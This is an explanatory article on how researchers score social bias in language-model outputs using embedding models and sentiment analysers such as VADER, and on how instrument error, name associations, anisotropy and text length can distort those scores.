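# Inherited bias in embedding models and sentiment analysers used to measure bias, and the checks on their scores

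## How a text is turned into a bias score

A language model is a program that writes text in answer to a prompt. Researchers who study its social biases want to know whether the text changes with the group of people it is about, for example whether women get warmer descriptions than men, or whether members of one ethnic group are all described alike. One answer rarely settles this, so they collect hundreds or thousands. Few teams can read that many closely, so most use a second program to turn each text, or each pair of texts, into a number. From those numbers they compute a *bias score*, a single figure meant to show how differently the model treats or describes the groups.

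The second program, the *instrument*, is usually an embedding model, which compares meanings, or a sentiment analyser, which rates tone. Both are built using human writing and human ratings, and some of the prejudice in that material can end up in the score.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for 50 short biographies of people from group A and 50 of people from group B, changing only the group word in the prompt. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*. They had four models write profiles of individuals, and indicated gender, race or age either outright ("Hispanic male") or through a first name ("Jose"). They could answer some of their questions by counting. When the prompt stated the gender, one of the models, Command R+, made 70% of the men and 18% of the women conservative. It is much harder to count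 whether group B's biographies are colder in tone or more interchangeable, so researchers use sentiment analysers and embedding models to measure these differences.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model (also called an embedder or encoder) turns a text into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but an embedding with only two can be drawn on graph paper as an arrow from the origin.

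Suppose three biographies have the embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3), each an arrow of length 5. The usual way to compare two embeddings is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the arrows point in almost the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the arrows are at a right angle. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so (6, 8), which points in the same direction as (3, 4) but is twice as long, has a similarity of exactly 1 with it.

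A small angle doesn't guarantee a similar meaning, because the angle depends on what the embedder learned, including the social associations it picked up from its training text.

### Three kinds of sentiment analyser

The oldest kind of sentiment analyser is a word list with rules. The best-known example is VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built for social media. They had ten people rate each of some 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 to +4, and kept about 7,500. "Good" has a rating of 1.9, "great" 3.1, and "horrible" −2.5. Rules then adjust the ratings for exclamation marks, capitals, intensifiers, negation and the word "but".

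*Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, which Hutto, Klein and colleagues wrote for a widely used Python toolkit, adds up the ratings of the listed words in a text. In "She was a good teacher," only "good" is on the list, so the sum is 1.9. The program then divides the sum by the square root of (sum² + 15), which keeps the result between −1 and 1 and gives a *compound score* of 0.44. "Very" adds 0.293 to the rating, so "a very good teacher" scores 0.49. A negation among the three preceding words multiplies the rating by −0.74, so "not a good teacher" has a sum of −1.406 and a compound score of −0.34. The program halves ratings before a "but" and multiplies those after it by 1.5, so "a good teacher but a horrible colleague" scores −0.59.

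Two features of this method affect bias scores. First, it adds up the word ratings, so a biography with ten words as positive as "good" scores 0.98. If a model writes longer biographies for group A, they can look warmer without being so. Second, the label a text gets depends on the cut-off. Hutto and Gilbert used +0.05 for positive and −0.05 for negative, which is the usual choice, but vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, a page of the tool's documentation, lists 0.5 as typical. With a cut-off of 0.05, the good teacher is positive and the not-good teacher negative, but with 0.5 both are neutral, as is the very good teacher.

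To build a *trained classifier*, which needs no list, developers take thousands of texts that people have labelled positive or negative and adjust the program's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The classifier often returns the probability of a label, so 0.98 means "almost certainly positive" and is a poor measure of how warm the text is. Some researchers use both kinds of analyser. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) examines how 56 models complete sentences that begin "We are" or "They are", and reports scores from VADER and from a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa.

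The newest kind of instrument is a *prompted language model*. The researcher writes an instruction, such as to rate the tone of a biography from −1 to 1, and uses the model's answer as the score. This method needs no labelled examples, but the score can depend on how the instruction is worded.

*Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) traces the rise in accuracy on the standard tests from about 82% for early classifiers that counted words to 97–98% for large language models, though sarcasm is still a weak point. These tests use film reviews, which, unlike most biographies, are written to give a verdict. VADER's own best result, a correlation of 0.88 with the average of 20 human raters, is for tweets. Older tools are still in use. For example, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used VADER to score text written by current models.

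### Three ways to build the score

With an instrument in hand, the researcher still has to decide what to compare.

**Swapping the group word.** The biographies come in pairs whose prompts differ only in the group, and the score measures how far the outputs differ. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) proposed this for sentiment. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, implements it in a software library in several forms. One, counterfactual sentiment parity, compares the share of each group's outputs that score above a threshold, and averages the absolute difference between the shares over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Another is the mean cosine similarity between paired outputs. Bouchard also notes that "Then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work" are the same answer, but a measure of word overlap counts them as different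 unless someone masks the pronouns first. An embedding model can also treat the two sentences as different.

**Comparing average sentiment.** This design needs no pairs. The researcher scores every biography and compares the group means, or the shares of positive and negative texts. *BOLD* (2021), a widely used collection of prompts cut from Wikipedia sentences, compared shares, using VADER with a cut-off of 0.5. In its gender part, 6.9% of the texts about men and 4.7% of those about women were negative, while the shares of positive texts hardly differed. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) reports its results in the same way, with negative sentiment highest for Hispanic and Latino Americans, at 12.6%. *MASCRDM* (2026), which also uses the BOLD prompts, computes a sentiment score for each group and counts values nearer zero as better. This rewards neutrality rather than equal treatment.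 A model whose texts score 0.30 for both groups would do worse than one whose texts score +0.05 for group A and −0.05 for group B.

*From Minds to Models* (Guidetti and Ryan, 2026) shows how fragile such comparisons can be. Guidetti and Ryan wrote 14 questions about people and customs in eight racial versions and a neutral one, and put the 126 prompts to three GPT models. Mean sentiment ranged from 0.27 for the Middle Eastern versions to 0.60 for the European ones. But the overall effect of race was only just significant at the conventional threshold (p = 0.042) and was not significant when they reran the analysis on ranks (p = 0.145). No two groups differed reliably from each other.

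**A bias score can compare how alike each group's texts are.** Fifty biographies make 1,225 pairs. If the average cosine similarity is 0.71 among group A's pairs and 0.78 among group B's, the model that wrote the biographies seems to describe B's members as more alike. This tendency is called *homogeneity bias*. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites work by Lee and colleagues in which models described socially subordinate groups, especially racial ones, more uniformly than dominant groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models write self-descriptions as people from different groups, and found that the descriptions varied less in meaning for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas than for other ethnic groups.

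### Three things called bias

So far "bias" has meant that the tested model writes differently about A and B. But the embedding model or sentiment analyser that scores the text can also be biased, if it gives different scores to texts that deserve the same one. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics of scores computed from generated text have raised this worry about the external models used.

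Statisticians use "bias" in a third sense, unrelated to prejudice, for an estimate that is off target on average. Any score based on the absolute size of a gap has this problem. Suppose A and B are treated identically, the instrument is perfect, and sentiment scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, about what Guidetti and Ryan observed. With 50 biographies per group, the two means will still differ by chance, and the absolute gap will average about 0.08. A reader who expects a fair model to score zero will mistake this sampling noise for bias.

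More biographies cure this last kind of bias. They do nothing for a biased instrument.

### Construct, reliability and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings terms from the social sciences to the study of fairness in computer systems. One of them is *construct*, which means a property that a score is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher quality or, for the biographies, hostility towards a group. Researchers have to infer a construct from something they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Treating VADER's compound score as a measure of hostility, for example, assumes that hostile biographies contain more negative words than friendly ones.

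*Reliability* is the extent to which similar inputs give similar outputs, for instance when someone repeats the measurement a month later. *Validity* is the extent to which the measurement captures the construct, which Jacobs and Wallach say is always a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random error to poor reliability and systematic error to poor validity. VADER always gives the same text the same score, but it would do so even if half its word ratings were wrong, so this consistency is not evidence of validity.

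Guidetti and Ryan run into a validity problem because sentiment scoring, they write, cannot separate a model's evaluation of a group from the mood of the history that a prompt brings up. An answer that mentions dispossession or war will contain negative words however respectful it is, so a low score may reflect its tone accurately but still be a poor measure of hostility. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity (whether a score measures what it is meant to measure) has received only limited attention in AI evaluation practice.

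### Where a measured gap comes from

Jacobs and Wallach model a measurement as the true value plus an error. It is often reasonable to assume that the errors scatter evenly around zero and so average out over many measurements. Their counter-example is self-reported height on dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so the error is correlated with gender and collecting more data will not remove it.

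The same reasoning applies to the biographies. For each group, the measured mean is the true mean plus the instrument's average error on that group's texts. Subtract one group from the other and the result is:

measured gap = true gap + difference in instrument error

Now suppose both groups' biographies have a true mean sentiment of 0.30, but the analyser subtracts 0.06 from any biography that contains group B's name. All of group B's biographies contain it, so group A measures 0.30 and group B measures 0.24. The researcher reports a gap of 0.06 against group B, although the true gap is zero. Audits have found that some real sentiment tools do react to names.

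A larger sample makes the analyser's error more likely to be mistaken for bias in the model. With the standard deviation of 0.5 from before and 50 biographies per group, a gap of 0.06 is well within the range of chance. With 5,000 per group, the same gap is six times its standard error, so any significance test will find it significant, even though it comes from the analyser and not the model. The error can also hide a real gap. If the model wrote more warmly about B, with a true mean of 0.36, both groups would measure 0.30 and the model would appear even-handed.

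An error that is equal for both groups does not distort the comparison between them. If the analyser subtracts 0.06 from every biography, both means are 0.24 and the difference is zero, as it should be. So an instrument can be quite inaccurate and still compare groups fairly. *Differential error*, meaning error that is larger for one group's texts than for the other's, does distort the comparison.

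An error that is the same for every text cancels out when two groups' mean scores are compared, but it may not when texts are classified by a cut-off. Suppose half of group A's biographies have a true sentiment of 0.10 and half 0.50, while all of group B's have 0.30. Both means are 0.30, and at a cut-off of 0.05 every biography is positive. If the analyser scores every biography 0.06 too low, the lower half of A's score 0.04 and become neutral. The share of positive texts is then 50% for A and 100% for B.

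One precaution is to remove the group's name from a text before scoring it. *BOLD* replaces names in its gender and race prompts with "Person" so that any bias in the metric towards a name doesn't affect the score. The text can still contain other words that hint at the group, and those may also bias the score.

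## Social associations that embedding models learn

Because of how embedding models learn, a name in a biography can move the biography's embedding closer to or further from that of a word such as "competent", even though a name is not evidence of how good someone is at their job.

### How names pick up associations

*A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025), a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, uses word2vec, an early method that remains popular, to explain how models learn embeddings. Developers train a small neural network to predict a word from the words around it, or the surrounding words from the word. Given "the cat" and "on the mat", for example, it should predict "sat". The weights the network learns for a word become the word's embedding, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. "Battery"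 and "charger" have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences.

Embedding models also learn associations for words that refer to people. If writers use "nurse" near "she" more often than near "he", or if newspapers print one group's names mostly in crime reports, the embeddings will reflect it. This kind of training cannot separate what a word means from the contexts it appears in. Newer embedding models are larger networks that take in whole passages, but they also learn from the contexts of words in human text.

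Many embedding models then go through a second stage, called contrastive training. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and adjust the model until paired texts get similar embeddings and unrelated texts get different ones. This makes the model better at comparing sentences, but it weakens the association between "nurse" and "she" only if the pairs bear on it, and few do. It may even give names more weight, since two texts that mention the same person usually belong together.

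Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tested two models with contrastive training. After a correction for the geometry of the embeddings, one of them associated maths and science with male terms and the arts with female terms about as strongly as models without contrastive training, or more strongly. They conclude that contrastive training does not eliminate bias from the earlier stage of training.

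### The word embedding association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the standard way to measure such associations by adapting the Implicit Association Test to embeddings. In the original test, people sort words and names into categories, and their reaction times indicate which concepts they associate most easily. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with cosine similarities. Using a model trained on text from the web, they reproduced a range of biases already found in people. Some were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects. In others, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, and male names were closer to career words while female names were closer to family words.

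The test starts with a single word *w* and two sets of attribute words, here P (pleasant, such as "love" and "peace") and U (unpleasant, such as "hatred" and "ugly"). The word's association is:

s(w) = mean cosine similarity of w with the words in P − mean cosine similarity of w with the words in U

Suppose an embedder gives these values for two names from group A and two from group B:

| Name | Mean cosine with P | Mean cosine with U | s |
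|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| B1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| B2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | −0.02 |

The average association is 0.08 for group A and 0 for group B. To get the effect size, *d*, the researcher divides the difference between these averages by the standard deviation of s across all four names, which is about 0.045. So *d* is about 1.8. The maximum is 2, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

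The researcher tests for significance by reshuffling the names between the groups many times and counting how often the reshuffled groups show a bigger difference. Four names can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so a result as extreme as this one would come up by chance one time in six. Real tests use between 6 and 32 words per group.

An effect size (d) of 1.8 is large, but it depends on how cleanly the two groups separate, not on how far apart they are. If every s in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.8. Anyone using the embedder to score texts needs the raw difference in cosine similarity, which many reports of the test omit. The results can also be unstable. When Ono and colleagues corrected for the geometry of the embeddings, 22 of 70 results gained or lost significance.

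### Associations in current embedders

*Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, 2025) applies a single-word version of the test to five commercial and open embedders. It compares each of 100,000 frequent English words with eight female words ("she", "daughter" and so on) and eight male ones. A word's effect size is the difference between its mean similarity to the female words and its mean similarity to the male words, divided by the standard deviation of its similarities to all 16.

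| Embedder | Words leaning female | Strongly female (d of 0.8 or more) | Strongly male |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 63% | 20,174 | 6,629 |
| BGE-M3 | 54% | 15,825 | 8,998 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 33% | 8,604 | 23,695 |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 29% | 9,275 | 34,546 |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 14% | 2,895 | 26,358 |

(For BGE, the paper contradicts itself: its text makes 54% of the words male.)

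These shares are hard to read as stereotypes, because it isn't plausible that 86% of the English vocabulary has masculine associations. Words such as "man" and "his" probably sit closer to words in general in Microsoft's model, which tilts every word towards the male side. The topics are better evidence of stereotypes. Words that leaned female clustered around health care, home decor, beauty, fashion and sexual content, and words that leaned male around technology, sports and business.

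The direction of gender associations also varies between models. Chuthamsatid and colleagues identified 622 words that all five models associate with large technology companies. In the Cohere, Google and Microsoft models, more than half of these words leaned male with at least a medium effect, and fewer than 10% leaned female. The words leaned female in OpenAI's model and showed little difference in BGE's. The same software engineer's biography might therefore be closer to male words in one model and to female words in another.

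Their results on race are weaker evidence. In every model, between 81% and 96% of words were closer to the "White" list than to the "Black" one. But ChatGPT wrote the lists, and they consist mostly of nationalities, such as "American" and "British" in the first and "Congolese" and "Haitian" in the second. An everyday English word may be closer to "American" for reasons that have little to do with race.

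Specialised embedders have similar associations. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025), which presents a model for matching people to jobs, reports significant links between gender and occupation in both embedders it tested. One link was no longer significant when the texts were compared using whole-sentence embeddings instead of piece by piece, so the result depends on the comparison method as well as the model.

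### Names that outweigh the story

Word lists show what an embedder associates with a name in isolation. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) tested how names affect the similarity scores between whole texts. In their opening example, a man called Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. A second version tells the same story in other words, but the man is called Jelani. In a third, Alejandro hunts the bird and eats it. Thirteen of 14 embedders rated the two Alejandro stories as more alike than the two kind stories. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for instance, scored the Alejandro pair 0.81 and the kind pair 0.74. Only Google's Gemini embedder correctly scored the kind pair higher, at 0.86 against 0.85.

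A broader test used short plot summaries of films and books, with 20 copies of each summary that differed only in the names of people and countries. Since the story is the same in every copy, their similarity should be close to 1, but it averaged between 0.68 and 0.89 across the 14 embedders. When only the people's names changed, the averages for the books were 0.75 to 0.91. The effect persisted when all the names came from one country (Spain, France or India).

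These experiments measure how much names matter, not whether any group's names do worse, but the effect can still distort a measurement of homogeneity bias. Suppose a language model writes equally varied lives for groups A and B but calls half of B's people Maria. An embedder will tend to rate B's biographies as more alike because of the repeated name. The language model's narrow choice of names is a real finding, but it is different from describing B's members as interchangeable.

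Manchanda and Shivaswamy's remedy is to anonymise text by having a language model delete the names of people, places and organisations before embedding. To test this, they wrote ten sets of three paragraphs: an original, a paraphrase with new names, and a paragraph with the original names but a different meaning. They measured how often an embedder gave a pair with the same meaning a higher similarity than a pair with different meanings. Guessing would score 0.5. Before anonymisation, the 14 embedders scored between 0.07 and 0.71, and 13 of them did worse than guessing. Afterwards, they all scored at least 0.94.

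The first test used only ten sets, designed so that the names would mislead. A second test, on ordinary news summaries, gives a better idea of the benefit. It compared the embedders' similarity scores with human ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries. The rank correlation rose only from 0.37 to 0.38 for text-embedding-3-large, and typically from about 0.26 to 0.33 for older open models. For Voyage AI's model, it fell from 0.36 to 0.32.

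### Gender without gender words

Manchanda and Shivaswamy instructed their language model to keep "he" and "she", so a text they count as anonymous can still reveal the person's gender.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested how well a classifier could guess a person's gender from an embedded biography. The biographies came from 24,000 synthetic CVs, half of them men's and half women's, and were embedded with nine models. With the original biographies, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for every embedder. With names, pronouns and titles removed, it was still right 75% to 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on these edited biographies was highest with text-embedding-3-large, the larger of the two OpenAI embedders tested. Contrastive training made little difference.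 The classifier scored 77.0% with MPNet and 75.4% with a version of MPNet trained for sentence similarity.

This result has limited implications for bias scores, for two reasons. First, the classifier also received structured information from the CVs, such as education and experience, and the results do not separate its contribution from that of the biographies. Second, a good embedding is supposed to preserve a text's content, so if women's biographies mention different topics or use different words, even an unbiased embedder would carry that information. The oldest embedders tested, which average fixed vectors for each word, did nearly as well as the newest, which suggests that most of the clues were in the words of the biographies.

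What the study does establish is that scrubbing a text of explicit gender words doesn't make the embedder blind to gender.

### From an association to a false bias score

A researcher can test whether a language model describes group A as more competent than group B by embedding each biography the model writes, along with the anchor sentence "This person is competent". The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is then used as the biography's competence score.

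Suppose also that the language model is perfectly fair and writes the same biography for both groups, with only the name changed. Two-number embeddings are enough to show what can go wrong:

1. The anchor sentence has the embedding (4, 3), and the biography without a name has (3, 4). Their similarity is 0.96.
2. In the embedder's training text, group A's names often appeared near words for success, and group B's less often. Adding a name from A therefore moves the biography to (3.2, 4), and a name from B moves it to (2.8, 4).
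3. The similarity with the anchor is now 24.8/(5 × 5.12) = 0.968 for A's biography and 23.2/(5 × 4.88) = 0.950 for B's.
4. The researcher repeats this with 50 pairs of biographies, finds a gap of about 0.018 in nearly every pair, and concludes that the language model portrays group B as less competent.

The true gap is zero, so the entire measured gap is differential error. Pairing the biographies is normally a good precaution, but here it makes the error more misleading. The texts are otherwise identical, so the gap hardly varies from pair to pair and will look like very strong evidence in a significance test. Real embedders combine a name with the rest of the text in more complex ways than adding its vector, and the size of the shift can vary between biographies, but the error arises in the same way.

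An early experiment by Google researchers showed that associations in an embedding model can affect sentiment scores. In *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters*, Packer, Halpern and colleagues (2018) trained sentiment classifiers for film reviews on top of five embedding models, then added "reviewed by" and a name to the end of 100 short reviews. Average sentiment differed between groups of names, by an amount that depended on the embedding model. A control classifier, trained on the same training reviews without an embedding model, confirmed that the differences came from the embeddings and not from the reviews.

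### Masking and reference models

In the worked example, masking the names fully corrects the scores, returning both biographies to (3, 4) and a similarity of 0.96. Actual biographies are harder to mask, as the recruitment study found, and masking can also remove what the researcher is looking for. If a language model writes that a woman from group B was "the first Black woman to run the hospital" and that a man from group A "ran the hospital", the mention of race and gender is itself a difference in treatment, which masking hides.

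The masking method also matters. Manchanda and Shivaswamy found that replacing names with placeholders such as "CHAR_A" worked slightly less well than deleting them, and that the embedding depended on which placeholder they chose. The masking program can also create a new differential error if it overlooks unfamiliar names more often than familiar ones, because it will then leave more names in one group's texts than in the other's.

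Dwyer and colleagues tried correcting the embeddings themselves, using a method that removes the direction in which, say, male and female words differ. Association tests then generally no longer detected bias, but a classifier could still predict from a word's corrected embedding which group the word had been associated with before the correction.

A third option is to compare the model with a reference. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for language models that have been trained further, with the original model as the reference. Further training rearranges a model's internal representations, so vectors from the two versions can't be compared directly. The method therefore describes every sentence by its cosine similarities to the same 1,000 neutral sentences. It then checks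 whether sentences about a group lie closer to positive statements ("This person is trustworthy") or to negative ones, and subtracts the original model's result from the new model's.

To test whether the measured shift in associations reflects bias in what models write, the researchers trained three families of models on harmful and harmless data, blended the resulting models in different proportions, and measured the bias in their writing. The shift correlated with the change in written bias in 15 of 18 settings. The correlation was as strong as 0.84 for Meta's Llama models, but close to zero in one setting for Google's Gemma.

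A researcher could compare two embedders in the same way, though Jeliński and colleagues did not test this. The comparison would show whether a new embedder places group B further from "competent" than an old one does, but not whether the old one was fair. If both embedders shift B's biographies by the same 0.018, the comparison would show no difference even though both produce the same false score. Models trained on similar text are likely to share associations of this kind, so comparison with a reference model may miss the largest errors. Jeliński and colleagues say that their method measures change and cannot certify either model as unbiased.

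### Do association tests predict anything?

Critics have long objected that association tests reveal little about how a system behaves. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021) compared tests on word embeddings with bias in the tasks that used those embeddings, across hundreds of trained models, and found no reliable correlation. In 2022, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for 19 newer models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*.

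*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models on Chilean surnames, some of which belong mostly to the country's elite. When the models had to guess a person's schooling from the surname alone, seven of the eight rated a prestigious background significantly more likely for elite surnames, by up to 62 percentage points. But when the same models scored applicants with identical qualifications, elite surnames brought no consistent advantage, and for five models any effect was negligibly small. The strength of a model's association did not predict its decisions (r = 0.20, p = 0.63), although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

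Jeliński and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They note that other researchers have found that reducing bias in a model also reduces bias in systems built on it. They also note that the strongest negative results concern older types of word embeddings.

The objection is much weaker, though, for an embedder used as a measuring instrument. In the critics' studies, a further step separates the association from the outcome. A classifier can learn to ignore names because they don't improve its predictions, and a language model can treat a surname as irrelevant to someone's qualifications. Cosine similarity has no such step, so whatever the embedder associates with the words in the text goes directly into the result. Rajwal and colleagues, for example, tried treating a low similarity between a model's reasoning and its answer as a sign of bias.

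A large effect size in an association test does not prove a bias score wrong. The test uses single words or short template sentences, while a biography may have 200 words, of which the name is one or two. The name's influence on the whole text might be too small to matter, and the effect size would not show this. A more informative check uses the texts the embedder will score, putting names from each group into the same biographies and recording how much the similarities change. If swapping names alone produces a gap of 0.018 and the study's main result is a gap of 0.020, only 0.002 is left to attribute to the language model.

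## What cosine similarity picks up besides meaning

Many embedders crowd their embeddings into a narrow range of directions, which researchers call *anisotropy*. Unrelated texts, which ought to have a cosine similarity near 0, can then have one of 0.8 or 0.9. The crowding can be tighter for long texts than for short ones, so a group with longer biographies may look more homogeneous just because of their length.

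### Crowded embeddings

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that word vectors crowd into similar directions in three early language models. In the last layer of one of them, GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of almost 1. A similarity score therefore means little without a baseline. A score of 0.95 is very high if random pairs average 0, but unusually low if they average 0.99. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average for random pairs.

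The baseline still varies widely between embedders. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same sentences through three embedders. The average similarity was about 0.2 with all-mpnet, 0.4 with bge-large and 0.8 with e5-large, although the three perform about equally well in practice. Training settings explain part of this. According to the page for a related model, *multilingual e5 base*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that model's similarities fall between about 0.7 and 1.0 because of a setting in its contrastive training. A Hugging Face note for an early version of BGE gives a range of 0.6 to 1. Both sources advise users to rely on the order of the scores, not their values. The order is enough for a search engine, which only has to rank documents, but a homogeneity score averages the values, so the embedder's baseline affects it.

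An embedder with a high baseline can still compare texts well, because an offset that all texts share raises every similarity but leaves their order mostly unchanged. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 encoders on pairs of sentences that people had labelled for similarity, and looked for simple measures that match the labels better than cosine does. In nine encoders, a few directions held much of the variation between texts, and the best alternative's rank correlation with the labels was 0.055 higher than cosine's. In the other ten, which included E5-large despite its high baseline, no alternative helped by a usable margin.

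### The mean pairwise cosine

Let H be the average cosine similarity over all pairs of a group's texts. There is a shortcut for computing it. Scale each of the n embeddings to length 1 and add them up to get a single vector, s. Then:

H = (s·s − n) / (n(n − 1))

Here s·s is the squared length of s. Multiplying it out gives the similarity of each pair of different texts, counted twice, plus the similarity of each text with itself. The self-similarities are all 1, so they add up to n. Subtracting n leaves only the pairs of different texts, and dividing by n(n − 1) gives their average similarity.

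Scaled to length 1, the three biographies (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3) become (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their sum is (2.2, 0.8), which has a squared length of 5.48, so H = (5.48 − 3)/6 = 0.41. Averaging the three pairwise cosine similarities, 0.96, 0.28 and 0, gives the same answer.

H is almost exactly the squared length of the group's average vector, s/n. The squared length exceeds H by only (1 − H)/n, which is 0.006 for 50 biographies with an H of 0.71. When vectors are averaged, their differences in direction partly cancel, while anything they have in common remains. Whatever the texts share therefore raises H, whether it is a topic, a repeated name or a stock opening phrase.

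Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured how much of H comes from such a common part in Reddit comments. They used two embedders trained to compare sentences, mpnet and BGE, and DeBERTa, a language model without that training. The average cosine similarity between random pairs of comments was 0.111 with mpnet, 0.520 with BGE and 0.924 with DeBERTa. A single direction accounted for 99.9% of H with DeBERTa, and for 94.4% even with mpnet.

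They also found that H rises when people discuss the same news. Comments from different threads became more alike for about two weeks around each of 30 American political events, while comments within the same thread did not. A language model that makes most of the people in group B nurses would raise H in a similar way, as would the one that named half of them Maria.

A common part of this kind becomes a differential error when one group's texts contain more of it than the other's.

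### Why longer texts look more alike

*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) showed that the embeddings of longer texts collapse into a narrow space, and attributed this to the models' attention mechanism, which smooths out differences as a text grows. Gao and colleagues attribute it to pooling, the step in which an embedder combines many pieces of text into one vector.

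Pooling sentence vectors by averaging them can raise the similarity between two texts even when their sentences are no more alike. Suppose each sentence vector has a squared length of 1, half from a part shared by all sentences and half from a part unrelated to the other sentences. Two one-sentence texts then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If each text instead averages four sentences, the shared part still contributes 0.5 to the squared length, but the individual parts partly cancel and contribute only 0.125. The similarity rises to 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

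Gao and colleagues argue that the effect comes more from varied content than from length. If four sentences repeat one point, the average of their embeddings stays close to each of them. But biographies tend to move from childhood to career to family, so longer ones usually cover more topics.

Punctuation can also affect cosine similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few dimensions dominated similarity in language models of the time, and that these dimensions were particularly sensitive to full stops and to the first position in a text.

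### The Reddit claim

Liu (August 2026) reported in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization and Shared Language Technology* that conservative political discussion changed after ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and progressive discussion did not. Liu used 6 million comments from 2019 to 2025 in two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, where users label their own politics, and computed H, a measure of how alike the comments were, with DeBERTa for each group and month. Conservatives' comments had been growing less alike, but after ChatGPT's launch their H was 0.0081 higher than the earlier trend predicted (p < 0.001). The result held under several statistical methods.

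Liu and Shu then re-examined it and found that H had mostly tracked the length of the comments. Conservatives in r/AskConservatives wrote 109 words per comment on average in 2019 and 61 in 2022, after which the average settled. H fell as the comments got shorter, which looked like growing diversity, and stopped falling when their length settled, which looked like a break in the trend.

To test the effect of length directly, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, which kept the comments and commenters the same at every length.

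| Embedder | H at 10 words | H at 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet | between 0.125 and 0.151 at all lengths, with no steady trend | |

The rise with DeBERTa is eight times the reported break. The rise with BGE is even larger, so training a model to compare sentences doesn't remove the problem. Parupudi's test placed BGE among the encoders for which cosine works well, so an embedder can pass that test and still be very sensitive to length.

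### The length-only placebo

The truncation test shows that length can change H, but not that length produced this particular result. To test that, Liu and Shu built a placebo by replacing every comment with a random comment of about the same length, drawn from both forums, all groups and all seven years. A 60-word comment by a conservative in 2023 might be replaced by a 60-word comment by a progressive in 2019. This preserved each month's mix of lengths but removed its topics, authors and politics. They then recomputed H, reran the whole analysis, and repeated the procedure 50 times.

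The placebo series for conservatives correlated at 0.97 with the real one. In the real data, conservatives' H rose 0.0089 more than progressives', relative to their earlier trends. In the placebo data, the difference was 0.0072, or 81% as large. More than half of the placebo runs were statistically significant.

Short comments might still differ from long ones in content, so Liu and Shu also ran a simulation with 8,000 long comments. For each group and month, they drew comments from this same pool and cut them to the lengths people had written that month. This reproduced 78% of the asymmetry with DeBERTa and 96% with BGE. The asymmetry with mpnet was much smaller, about 0.003, but the simulation reproduced all of it, so length affects mpnet too.

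### Comparing texts of similar length

The corrected measure sorts comments into five length bands, with cut-offs at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. It computes H within each band and gives the five results equal weight. Suppose there were only two bands, and H was always 0.88 among short comments and 0.97 among long ones. If people started writing shorter comments, the overall H would fall, but the average of the two bands would stay at 0.925 because their weights don't depend on how many comments each contains.

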